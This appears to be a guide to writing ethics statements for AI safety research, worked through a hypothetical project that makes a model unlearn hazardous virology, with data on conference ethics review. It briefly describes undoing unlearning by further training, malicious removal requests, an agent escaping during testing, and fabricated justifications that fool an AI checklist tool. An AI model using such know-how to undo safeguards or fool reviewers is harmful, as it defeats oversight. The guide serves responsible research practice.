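USENIX's 2025 guidelines link beneficence to consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their outcomes, and respect for persons to deontological ethics, which is about duties and rights. If the two approaches lead to the same decision, recording both arguments gives readers more confidence in it. If the decisions differ, USENIX wants authors to explain which approach they followed and why.

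With seven stakeholders and four principles, the team could write 28 answers, which wouldn't fit on the one page that USENIX allowed in 2026. It makes more sense to use the principles to check for gaps and then write about the few answers that affected a decision.

### Harms, precautions and residual risk

USENIX asks authors to describe how the research procedures may have affected each stakeholder and, separately, how publication may affect them, now and later. The hypothetical team's list is a risk as soon as the team compiles it, because someone could steal it even if the team never publishes. The code for unlearning does little harm until the team releases it.

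USENIX counts violations of rights as harms even when they cause no injury or financial loss. For example, a government could use the team's code to remove knowledge of a massacre from a popular model. This might not physically hurt anyone, but the model's users would lose access to information they had a right to.

Each precaution should address a particular harm. ACL Rolling Review mentions gated release, monitoring for misuse and publishing defences along with attacks. Gated release of the list would make it harder for an attacker to find the right papers, but it wouldn't prevent censorship, because a censor has no use for virology papers. The team should describe its precautions precisely enough for a reviewer to criticise them. A reviewer can check "two of us will review each application and confirm it with the applicant's institution", but not "we will share the list responsibly".

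Authors should report the residual risk that remains after their precautions, even if they fear rejection, because a reviewer who finds an obvious risk that they left out will probably think worse of them.

If the team finds a weakness in a model that other people are using, the statement should say whom the team told and how they responded. USENIX expects researchers to tell the responsible party as soon as they discover a weakness, unless they have a convincing reason to wait, and may reject a paper if its authors neither did so nor had such a reason. USENIX suggests going through a coordinating body such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, when many organisations need to fix the same problem.

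Much of this may seem to belong in the limitations section, but Davis and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose. Limitations concern what the results can establish, while ethics concerns what the researchers ought to do and what they owe other people. Testing only one benchmark is a limitation, and it becomes an ethical matter if a developer might release a dangerous model because of its score on that benchmark.

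### Separate reasons for proceeding and for publishing

USENIX asks authors to justify doing the research and publishing it separately. A team can have good reasons to run an experiment but not to release everything it produced. USENIX also tells authors to accept that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to do the research, or not to publish it.

To justify proceeding, the hypothetical team should explain why it couldn't use a safer topic. Earlier researchers made a model forget a series of novels, and the team could learn a lot by doing the same. But novels don't overlap with useful science the way dangerous virology does, so the team couldn't use them to test whether unlearning leaves ordinary biology intact. This is a decent reason for using some hazardous papers, though perhaps not the worst ones.

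The reasons for publishing depend on the results, so the team can't settle them in advance. If unlearning works, developers may want the code. If it fails, they may still want to know, but the paper is less useful and the list is just as dangerous. The effort already spent on the project isn't a reason to publish.

### Five questions about a protective mechanism

A general stakeholder analysis can miss problems that are specific to misuse-reducing mechanisms. The team should also answer these questions:

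- **What happens if someone undoes it?** The team should attack its own model and report the cheapest attack that worked, including the number of training steps. It should also test whether ordinary further training undoes the edit by accident.
- **What else could someone aim it at?** Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, survey unlearning as a response to personal information, copyrighted material and hazardous knowledge alike. Since people already aim the technique at such different things, the team can't plausibly claim that another target never occurred to it.
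- **Which artefacts are hazardous on their own?** For this project the main one is the list. A script that restores the deleted knowledge might be another.
- **Who gains power over users?** Whoever chooses the forget set decides what everyone else can learn from the model. If a developer lets the public request removals, this power can also go to strangers. As *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* demonstrates, a malicious user can write a removal request that makes a model less useful for everyone else.
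- **What false confidence may it create?** A developer who would have kept a dangerous model private might release it after applying the team's method. If the method then fails, the public is worse off than if the team had never invented it.

Authors are most likely to skip the question about false confidence, because answering it means advising readers not to rely too much on the authors' own invention. Still, nobody is better placed to give that advice, and a developer in a hurry may read only the abstract and a table of scores.

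### A model statement for the unlearning project

The left column below is a complete statement of about 250 words, with invented results. The right column explains what each sentence adds.

| Statement | What the sentence adds |
|---|---|
| We trained an open-weight model to forget how to grow and handle dangerous viruses, using published papers and no human subjects. | The same facts as the one-line statement, without the claim that they rule out ethical concerns |
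| If developers adopt the method, fewer people will be able to get such help, but biologists may get worse answers to legitimate questions. | Who may gain and who may lose |
| To do the work, we compiled a list of hazardous papers, which we kept encrypted because it would save an attacker much of the search. | A harm from doing the work, and a precaution |
| Team members could leave this task without giving a reason. | The wellbeing of the team, including its junior members |
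| We went ahead because earlier tests on harmless topics could not show whether unlearning can separate dangerous virology from ordinary biology. | The reason for proceeding, and why a safer experiment wouldn't do |
| The effect is fragile: 300 steps of further training restored most of the lost knowledge. | What happens if someone undoes the mechanism |
| Developers should therefore not rely on our method to make a more capable model safe to release. | A warning against false confidence |
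| Anyone could use our code to remove other knowledge, such as reports of a government's crimes, and we cannot prevent this. | Another target, and a residual risk |
| Because whoever chooses the texts decides what users can learn, we publish the broad topics that we removed. | Who gains power over users, and a way for users to notice |
| We are releasing the paper, the code and the edited model, whose original is already public. | What the team is releasing, and why the edited model has little marginal uplift |
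| Only approved researchers can have the list, and one of them could still leak it. | The hazardous artefact, the precaution and the risk that remains |
| We are publishing because developers are already considering unlearning and need to know how easily it fails. | A separate reason for publishing |
| This reasoning assumes that they will act on our results; if they do not, a leaked list could do more harm than our paper does good. | The assumption behind the decision |

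A reviewer can disagree with almost any of these sentences, for example by arguing that the team should have used less hazardous papers or that access to the list is not restricted enough. With the one-line statement, the reviewer could dispute only "no ethical concerns" and would have to work out the project's risks for themselves.

The team would need to rewrite the statement if its results were different. For example, if the edit survived 10,000 steps of further training, the warning to developers could be milder, but the sentence about censorship would have to be stronger, because a censor's edit would also be hard to undo.

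For a venue that follows the USENIX guidelines, the team should add a sentence or two about the principles it considered. There is room for this, since 250 words take up well under a page.

### How much depends on adoption?

According to the last sentence of the model statement, the case for publishing depends on what developers do. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much.

Suppose that releasing everything, including the list, leads to 3 extra harmful successes a year, meaning cases in which someone sets out to cause harm and manages it. If every developer used the mechanism, it would prevent 8 a year. Let s be the adoption share, from 0 (nobody uses it) to 1 (everybody does), and assume that the benefit grows in proportion to s. The net number of harmful successes prevented each year is:

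N = 8s − 3

This is positive only if 8s is greater than 3, so s must exceed 3/8, or 0.375.

| Adoption share | Prevented | Caused | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 0.375 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | +5 |

Two teams could agree that the mechanism would prevent 8 harmful successes if every developer adopted it, and that the release would cause 3, yet reach opposite decisions because one expects half of developers to adopt it and the other expects a quarter. The paper's experiments can't show which team is right, because they test the mechanism and don't measure s, the share of developers who would adopt it. The claim "This work will make AI safer" relies on the unstated assumption that s is high. USENIX's 2025 guidelines encourage authors to state and justify such assumptions. The team could ask a few developers whether they would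 use the method, and estimate what it would cost them.

Even a correct adoption share can overstate the net benefit, because attackers can choose their model. If nine out of ten equally capable models used the mechanism, s would be 0.9 and the formula would give a net benefit of 4.2. But if attackers all switched to the tenth model, the mechanism would prevent nothing and the true figure would be −3.

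The estimate of 8 may also be too high. If it assumes that nobody undoes the edit, but half the people the edit should have stopped do undo it, full adoption prevents only 4 harmful successes, and the adoption share has to exceed 0.75. If full adoption prevents fewer than 3, no amount of adoption is enough.

Timing matters too, because an attacker can use the list on the first day, while developers may take years to adopt a safeguard. If s is 0 in the first year, 0.25 in the second, 0.5 in the third and 0.75 in the fourth, the yearly results are −3, −1, +1 and +3. It would take four years for the release's benefits to offset its harms.

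The team has little control over adoption, but it can reduce the harm. If restricting the list cuts the extra harmful successes from 3 to 1, s has to exceed only 0.125, so the case for publishing holds even with a much more pessimistic guess for s. Developers can still adopt the method, because they need the code rather than the list.

### What a rights-based view adds

The calculation treats one prevented harm as compensation for one caused. With full adoption, the net benefit is 5, but 3 harmful successes still occur that would not have happened without the release. The victims are probably not the people the mechanism protects, and nobody asked them to accept the risk. Someone who takes rights seriously would say that a net benefit does not fulfil the team's obligations to them.

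The calculation also leaves out censorship. Because 8s − 3 counts only harmful successes, the result would be the same even if a million people lost access to part of their history.

A rule against imposing a serious risk on people when the team could achieve much the same good without doing so is more workable than a very strict rights-based view. The strict view would forbid any publication that might contribute to a violation of somebody's rights, which would rule out most research on attacks and a lot of research on defences. It also matters that an attacker, not the team, would choose to do the harm. Many people think enabling someone else's wrongdoing is less bad than doing wrong oneself, though it isn't blameless when the wrongdoing is easy to foresee.

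Under that rule, the team shouldn't publish the list openly even if s is 1, because gated release would provide most of the same scientific value. The calculation also favours restricting the list, so the team can give both reasons. The two approaches may still lead to different conclusions about the code. The expected benefits could favour releasing it, while someone concerned about censorship might object that the people censored would have no say in the decision. If the team releases the code, it should acknowledge this objection and explain why it wasn't decisive, for instance because governments already have easier ways to censor a chatbot.

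### Common faults

An IRB exemption may be worth mentioning, but it concerns only participants, so it doesn't clear the research as a whole. If a team's work involves human subjects and the team has no IRB, USENIX wants the team to say so plainly.

**Copying an earlier paper's reasoning.** Suppose a 2024 paper released its forget set openly because models were then too weak to use it. A team that copies this argument in 2026 is claiming, without checking, that today's models are also too weak. The USENIX warning against relying on precedent applies here too. The team can still use the earlier paper as a source of questions.

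Safety researchers are especially prone to naming only benefits, because their work is meant to prevent harm. A statement that unlearning "protects the public" describes what the team hopes for and leaves out what might go wrong.

A team that starts out wanting to release its list can usually think of an argument for it. USENIX tells authors to ask how someone who wasn't involved would judge the research. The team could give a colleague the facts without revealing its preference and ask what they recommend.

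In the ethics statement, authors should name who might misuse the method and what they would do with it. "Like any technology, our method could be misused" is too general, because it is true of nearly everything.

A chatbot can produce a decent set of stakeholders in seconds, but the team still has to do the thinking, because an ethics statement depends on knowing details such as the dangerous list on the team's server. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT composed much of the first draft of their guide, under human supervision and revision, which is less of a problem for a general guide. USENIX's 2027 call makes authors responsible for AI-generated text as if they had written it themselves.

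### How long should a statement for low-risk work be?

An ethics statement of two to four sentences is usually enough for low-risk work, which fits the limited analysis that USENIX now expects of most papers. Davis and colleagues worry that ethics rules could deter useful security research while attackers continue. They want reviewers to consider harms to real stakeholders rather than "overblown hypothetical ones".

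Suppose another team finds a way to run an existing public benchmark 30 percent faster. It could write:

> We make a public benchmark faster to run and release no new questions, data or models. Someone looking for a model to misuse could also test models more cheaply, but they would save only a few dollars per test. We are therefore releasing our code in full.

This statement names a possible misuser, estimates the marginal uplift and gives a reason for the release in about 50 words. "There are no ethical concerns" does none of this. If a team can't explain in a sentence or two why the likely harm is small, it should do the full analysis before deciding that its work is low-risk.

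## Does ethics review improve this research, or mainly delay it?

Conference ethics review seldom delays a paper, and it gets some authors to explain their decisions or change them. Whether it prevents any harm is unknown. At NeurIPS in 2021, ethics reviewers worked while authors were already replying to their ordinary reviews, so flagging a paper for ethics review didn't normally postpone the decision. The long waits that researchers complain about come mainly from IRBs, which rarely review research without human subjects.

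Most of the evidence comes from computer security and from machine learning as a whole. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for AI safety papers.

### What security papers report

In *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) read all 1,154 papers published at four leading security conferences in 2024. Security research is a useful comparison because it also involves building attacks and often has no human participants. None of the four conferences required authors to discuss ethics that year.

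| What the paper reported | Papers | Share of 1,154 |
|---|---|---|
| Some discussion of ethics | 315 | 27.3% |
| Disclosure of a vulnerability | 257 | 22.3% |
| A weighing of harms against benefits | 159 | 13.8% |
| Approval from a review board | 121 | 10.5% |

The shares of papers reporting ethics approval and disclosure are not as worrying as they may seem, because a study with no participants needs no approval and a team that found no flaw has nothing to disclose. The share that weighed harms against benefits matters more here, since researchers can do that whether or not a study has participants. Even so, many of the 839 papers with no ethics discussion contained proofs or better system designs, and in some of them there may have been little to weigh.

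Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 (88 percent) discussed ethics, compared with 213 (about 21 percent) of the other 1,038. Reviewers expect a paragraph about consent and approval when a study has participants, and researchers who run such studies have checklists to follow. The hypothetical unlearning team would be in the group without human subjects, where most papers don't discuss ethics.

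Researchers can think carefully about ethics without discussing it in their papers. In interviews with 24 security researchers, Sri Ramulu and colleagues heard about much more ethical reasoning than they had found in print. Several interviewees had dropped ideas they couldn't pursue ethically, such as replicating sophisticated cyberattacks on a university network, and counts of published papers miss these dropped projects.

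### How consistent are the decisions?

The interviewees had no common ethical standard. Many relied on instinct, experience or what their advisers had taught them. One complained that colleagues want ethics to be black and white, yet may object to an attack on an American company's firewall while accepting one on China's Great Firewall. Another said an American reviewer had objected to a study because the reviewer assumed that students share rooms, which they didn't at the interviewee's university.

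They also disagreed about what to do with a paper whose authors had already behaved badly. One wanted to reject it at once, another would publish everything so that others could learn from it, and a third thought that banning such papers comes too late to help. A paper's outcome could therefore depend on who reviewed it.

Reviewers mostly have to judge the authors' account of what they did. "You can determine if they address the ethics issues in their write-up," one interviewee said, but not whether the research was ethical. Most interviewees who had dealt with a conference's ethics committee still found it helpful. The sample probably leans towards people who care about ethics, because everyone in it had agreed to an interview about it.

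### The impact statements of 2020

NeurIPS required impact statements for one year, and *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected them from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10 percent of papers effectively opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable", which the conference allowed. The opt-out rate was 25 percent for theory papers and 2 percent for applications papers.

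Authors wrote more readily about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues found an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative" per statement. They call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without using any such word. Misuse was a fairly minor theme. "Malicious" appeared 113 times across all the statements, compared with 403 times for "privacy".

For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos closely read 300 of the statements, stopping when new ones added little. Some authors listed only benefits. Others discussed only technical effects, or said the consequences were hard to discuss because they would depend on the application. A team working on unlearning could easily say the same about the use of its method for censorship.

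The poor quality of the statements may be due as much to the instructions as to the authors. NeurIPS gave little guidance, and its rules seemed to conflict. According to one page, a statement couldn't by itself cause a rejection, but according to the call for papers, ethical considerations could. Ashurst and colleagues conclude that one year with so little guidance isn't enough to judge what such a requirement might achieve.

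### What happened to flagged papers

Several conferences have published counts of their ethics reviews. The table combines the NeurIPS figures with those in NAACL (2021), ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021) and ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024).

| Conference | Flagged or referred | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 265 of 9,122 submissions | 8 conditional acceptances, all later accepted; 1 rejection on ethical grounds |
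| NAACL 2021 | 143 of 1,797 in the main track | 7 conditional acceptances |
| ACL 2021 | About 247 | 50 referred in error; about 115 had only common issues |
| NeurIPS 2022, datasets track | 81 | 31 confirmed issues, 4 of them severe |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 75 selected for full review; 4 recommendations to reject |

Most of the conditions at NAACL were requests to clarify procedures for human subjects, so they would have done little to improve a paper like the invented team's. At NeurIPS in 2021, some ethics reviewers asked for more than clearer writing, including changes that could affect misuse, such as new experiments, a different dataset or limits on distributing code and data. Authors replied to only 31 percent of the ethics reviews, though some made significant improvements.

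All 31 confirmed cases at NeurIPS in 2022 came from the datasets and benchmarks track. Four were severe, or about one in 110 of that track's 447 submissions, which are a better basis for comparison than the whole conference's. NeurIPS gave no such breakdown for the main track, where reviewers flagged 419 papers and a manual check found no apparent issue in 103 of them.

At NeurIPS 2021, whether a paper got an ethics review depended a lot on luck. As an experiment, the conference sent 882 papers to two independent committees. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and reviewers on the other flagged 22, but the two groups had only 3 papers in common. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the flags weren't purely random.

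Ethics reviewers were more consistent than that once they were reviewing a paper. Among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw no issue in about 35 percent, neither cleared the paper in 39 percent, and they split on the other 26 percent, based on percentages NeurIPS published. If they had cleared papers at the same overall rate but decided independently, they would have split on about half.

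Reviewers flagged a smaller share of submissions in 2023, which NeurIPS took as a sign that researchers were treating ethics more seriously. The share could also have fallen because reviewers had become less attentive. NeurIPS had also just begun requiring main-track reviewers to name a specific area of concern, which may have discouraged careless flags.

### Could a study show that review prevents harm?

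Suppose an ethics reviewer persuades the invented team to restrict its list of hazardous papers, and nobody ever misuses the list. The reviewer may have prevented an attack, or perhaps no attacker wanted the list. We can't tell which by counting statements, flags and rejections, or by asking researchers what they think.

A randomised trial could in principle, but serious misuse is too rare. Imagine that one in 1,000 hazardous releases leads to a serious attack, and that review halves this rate. If p₁ is the rate without review and p₂ the rate with it, the usual approximation for the number of releases in each group is:

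n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5 percent significance level. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.0005, n is about 47,000. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions of every kind in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and very few can have come with a hazardous artefact.

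Researchers could more easily test whether review changes what teams release. If 60 percent of teams would openly publish a hazardous artefact without early advice, and 40 percent would with it, the study would need only about 95 teams in each group by the same formula. Biosecurity experts who didn't know which teams had received advice could then judge how much each release would help an attacker. Their ratings would be a closer measure of harm than the length of a statement, though they still wouldn't count prevented attacks.

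USENIX's rule changes also happen to allow a comparison. Discussing ethics was optional for authors in 2024, compulsory in 2025 and 2026, and is optional again for 2027. Repeating the 2024 count for each year could show whether more authors weighed harms while the rule was in force, and whether they stopped afterwards. Hantke and colleagues used 20 interviews and a keyword search to study how ethics practices at these conferences changed, but the search covers papers from 2000 to 2024, before discussion became compulsory.

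### Statements as a formality

Some of the security researchers expected compulsory ethics sections to become boilerplate, and the NeurIPS experience partly supports this. In a survey of 50 researchers that both studies of the 2020 statements cite, most authors finished their statement in under two hours, and nearly half in under an hour. At an hour each, statements for that year's 9,467 submissions would have taken nearly five years of full-time work in total, and they often changed nothing.

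But some authors took the task seriously. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model, and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. Some surveyed researchers who supported the requirement said that thinking the questions through was the most valuable part. Doing so can help a team even if the statement it writes is dull.

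Conferences could get more from a shorter requirement that asks authors to name one decision they made differently because of a possible harm, or to explain why they had none to make. The hypothetical team would write that it restricted its list. Authors could make up an answer, but a false claim about a release decision is easier to check than a general claim to have considered the effects on society.

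### Reviewers without the right expertise

NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers in 2021, and 92 of them had expertise in discrimination, bias or fairness. Its list of specialities had no category for weapons or biosecurity; the closest was "inappropriate potential applications", with human rights as its example. Reviewers with that background could probably spot the censorship risk in the unlearning project, but they might not know whether the list of virology papers was trivial or alarming.

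Security conferences have similar gaps in expertise. One of Sri Ramulu and colleagues' interviewees said that when cryptographers claim a benefit for their mathematics, a reviewer from another area may simply have to believe them. Another thought that ethics committee members sometimes lacked the knowledge to judge the papers they received.

Conferences should bring in specialists for a few papers, as the WMDP team did for its questions, rather than abandon review. A generalist can still ask who would want a hazardous file, what the team has done to protect it, and whether anyone with relevant knowledge has looked at it. Specialists are needed mainly when the answer depends on technical details. Conferences should keep the number of specialists small, because everyone who receives the file could leak it.

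### Review after the work is done

*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research (2021)*, which introduces a review board at Stanford, points out that conferences can enforce their requirements only at the end of a project. It argues that review should begin before a team settles on its data, models and methods. The security researchers had the same complaint, and one called the failure to act earlier "pretty fundamentally broken".

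The problem is worse for research without participants. Interviewees who ran user studies or tested live systems usually thought about ethics while designing the project. Some who did more technical work said ethical questions came up only when they were deciding how to present their results. By then the hypothetical team would have compiled its list and might have posted a preprint.

Late review can still improve decisions about releasing unpublished material, which are often the most important decisions for preventing misuse. It can't undo an agent's escape during testing or retrieve a file that somebody has already copied. Researchers who expect ethics questions when they submit a paper may also plan their next project differently, though no one has measured how often this happens.

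Many interviewees wanted a body for the whole field that researchers could consult while planning a study, but they didn't know who would staff it or pay for it. A modest version seems feasible, with a conference's existing ethics reviewers holding a few advisory sessions a year. Because the advice would be voluntary, the most careless teams would probably stay away, but teams that were unsure could get help before building something hazardous.

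### The burden on safety research

NeurIPS has searched submissions for words such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition" to find papers that reviewers missed. A similar search for "pathogen" would flag a paper on removing models' knowledge of viruses, because such a paper has to mention its subject. The search would miss a paper with no alarming words that makes models 10 percent better at planning experiments, even though that paper may help an attacker more.

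Companies can also release a powerful model without submitting anything to a conference. A security researcher with industry experience told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that academics tend to be too cautious while industry is "dramatically under-cautious", and called this a double standard.

This is a serious objection to how reviewers choose papers. If they discourage a useful safeguard while letting a riskier capability through, the public may be worse off. The remedy is to ask the same questions about both papers, mainly what each release would let someone do that they couldn't do before. The objection wouldn't justify publishing the unlearning team's list, which would be just as useful to an attacker even if every company behaved irresponsibly.

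Conference organisers can't fix the gap in industry by themselves. Governments, or the companies' customers and investors, would have to do that. Until then, a conference can at least avoid giving safety teams extra paperwork for the same level of risk.

### People who face no review

Government weapons programmes and people planning attacks won't fill in an ethics checklist or wait for a conference such as NeurIPS to review their work. If review restrained only people with good intentions, it would slow defenders without changing attackers' abilities.

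Attackers use what well-meaning people publish. Ethics review can make a difference when an attacker would struggle to produce an artefact alone, as a novice might with a list of hazardous papers. It can do little about a well-funded laboratory that could compile the list in a week. When the artefact is already public, reviewers should approve the paper quickly because there is almost nothing left to protect.

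Restrictions also hinder defenders, so a reviewer should ask which attackers and which defenders a restriction would stop. A restriction that blocks five safety groups and no plausible attacker makes things worse, even if it seems responsible.

### Academic freedom

Reviewers can mistake their own politics for ethics, as the remark about the two firewalls suggests. They can also discourage research without rejecting anything. A student who has heard that papers on weapons get into trouble may choose another subject, and that loss will go unrecorded. NeurIPS reports that 29 percent of flagged papers in 2021 were withdrawn, compared with 20 percent of all submissions. Fear of ethics review might explain some of the difference, but reviewers had also flagged papers simply because they disliked them, and authors tend to withdraw papers after bad reviews.

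Ethics review has imposed only mild direct restrictions so far. Rejections on ethical grounds are rare, and the chairs of the 2022 NeurIPS ethics review wanted norms that would educate authors about dual use instead of penalising them. A rejected team can still publish elsewhere, which limits both what review can prevent and the damage a prejudiced reviewer can do.

Reviewers should distinguish a conclusion that people may dislike, which others can answer with evidence, from an artefact that someone could use to hurt people. It is harder to present a political objection as a safety concern if reviewers have to name the artefact, the likely user and the harm, and authors can reply.

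### A short screening first

Proportionate review gives every project a brief check and sends only the riskier ones to experts. ACL's conferences already do something like this. In 2024, ethics chairs screened the 391 flagged papers and chose 75 for full review. The reviewers reached 56 decisions. They found no issue in 1 paper, minor issues in 24 and major issues in 27, and they recommended rejecting 4.

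Only one of the 56 papers that ACL's chairs selected had no issue. NeurIPS sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers in 2021, and both reviewers cleared about a third of them. Screening therefore seems to save experts from reading many harmless papers. The comparison slightly favors ACL, because a chair also took part in each decision and may have been reluctant to clear a paper that the chairs had selected. The figures also don't show how many of the papers that the chairs screened out had problems.

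Screening can also reduce the expert time spent on papers that raise only common issues. In 2021, ACL's committee gave these papers one reviewer instead of two. Screening needn't take long. For its 2025 conference, ACL aimed to sort flagged papers within 48 hours. Alikhani and Prabhakaran warn that flagging too many papers burdens reviewers and might hold back valuable research, and a quick first check reduces both problems.

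These screenings start with the flags, which are unreliable. For safety research, a conference could instead ask every author whether the work restores a removed ability, weakens a safeguard or gathers scattered hazardous information. These three questions would make biology's criteria selective enough for language models. The unlearning team would answer yes to the third, and an expert would then look at its list and the plan for sharing it.

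Some authors would wrongly answer no. The conference could check a random sample of the papers that answered no, much as the new US biology policy allows for researchers' own assessments. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 safety papers answer yes to at least one question. If experts read those and 5 percent of the others, they would read about 79 papers instead of 1,000. The sample would probably miss most individual mistakes, but it would show how common they were and give authors a reason to take the questions seriously.

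This seems the best available arrangement for research like the invented team's. Someone writing a harmless paper would need a few minutes to complete it. Moving it to the start of a project would also be easy, because a team can answer all three questions before collecting any data.

### Can reviewers keep up?

Conferences were struggling to find enough good reviewers before AI systems began doing much of the research. NeurIPS submissions more than doubled between 2020 and 2025. The conference's organisers warned that late reviews, poor reviews and bad communication threatened its long-term sustainability (Koniusz, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*). ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference and needed 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people, or about four per reviewer (ICLR, 2026).

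The number of ethics reviewers needed looks manageable by comparison. NeurIPS reported that reviewers flagged 3.77 percent of submissions in 2023. At that rate, they would flag about 813 of 21,575 submissions. With two reviews per paper and five papers per ethics reviewer, the conference would need about 325 ethics reviewers, fewer than the 396 it had in 2023. If submissions doubled again, it would need about 650, and few of the extra volunteers would probably know much about viruses or cyberweapons.

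Timing adds to the difficulty because the main two weeks of ethics review at NeurIPS 2026 overlapped with ICML, where many of the reviewers were probably busy.

AI has also made papers much easier to write. NeurIPS (2026) ran an AI-text detector on the 969 submissions to its position paper track, and 273 of them (28.2 percent) got the maximum score. That score means the detector flagged every passage as likely to contain AI-generated text, but a machine may not have written the whole paper. Detectors make mistakes, and position papers may not be typical of research papers. Still, because AI can write a fluent ethics statement, such a statement is now weaker evidence that anyone thought about ethics.

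When AI agents do the research, the authors may not know what hazards they have created. Suppose a team asks an agent to assemble a forget set, the material a model will be trained to unlearn, and the agent searches the literature, ranks the papers and saves the list within an hour. A researcher doing this by hand would have spent weeks with the material and might have become uneasy, whereas this team could reach the submission deadline without anyone having opened the file.

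AI could do some of the checking too. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 that offered authors a GPT-4 tool to compare their checklist answers with their papers. Authors submitted 234 papers to the tool. Of the 78 people who answered a survey, over 70 percent found it useful, and 35 described specific changes they would make. The most common complaint was inaccuracy, and some authors found the tool too strict.

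Goldberg and colleagues found that an author could use AI to rewrite the justifications with fabricated claims and get a more lenient assessment. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but better reading may not solve this problem. A similar tool could apply the three screening questions to every submission and flag the artefacts that deserve attention, but someone should still try the download link if a team claims that only approved researchers can open its list.
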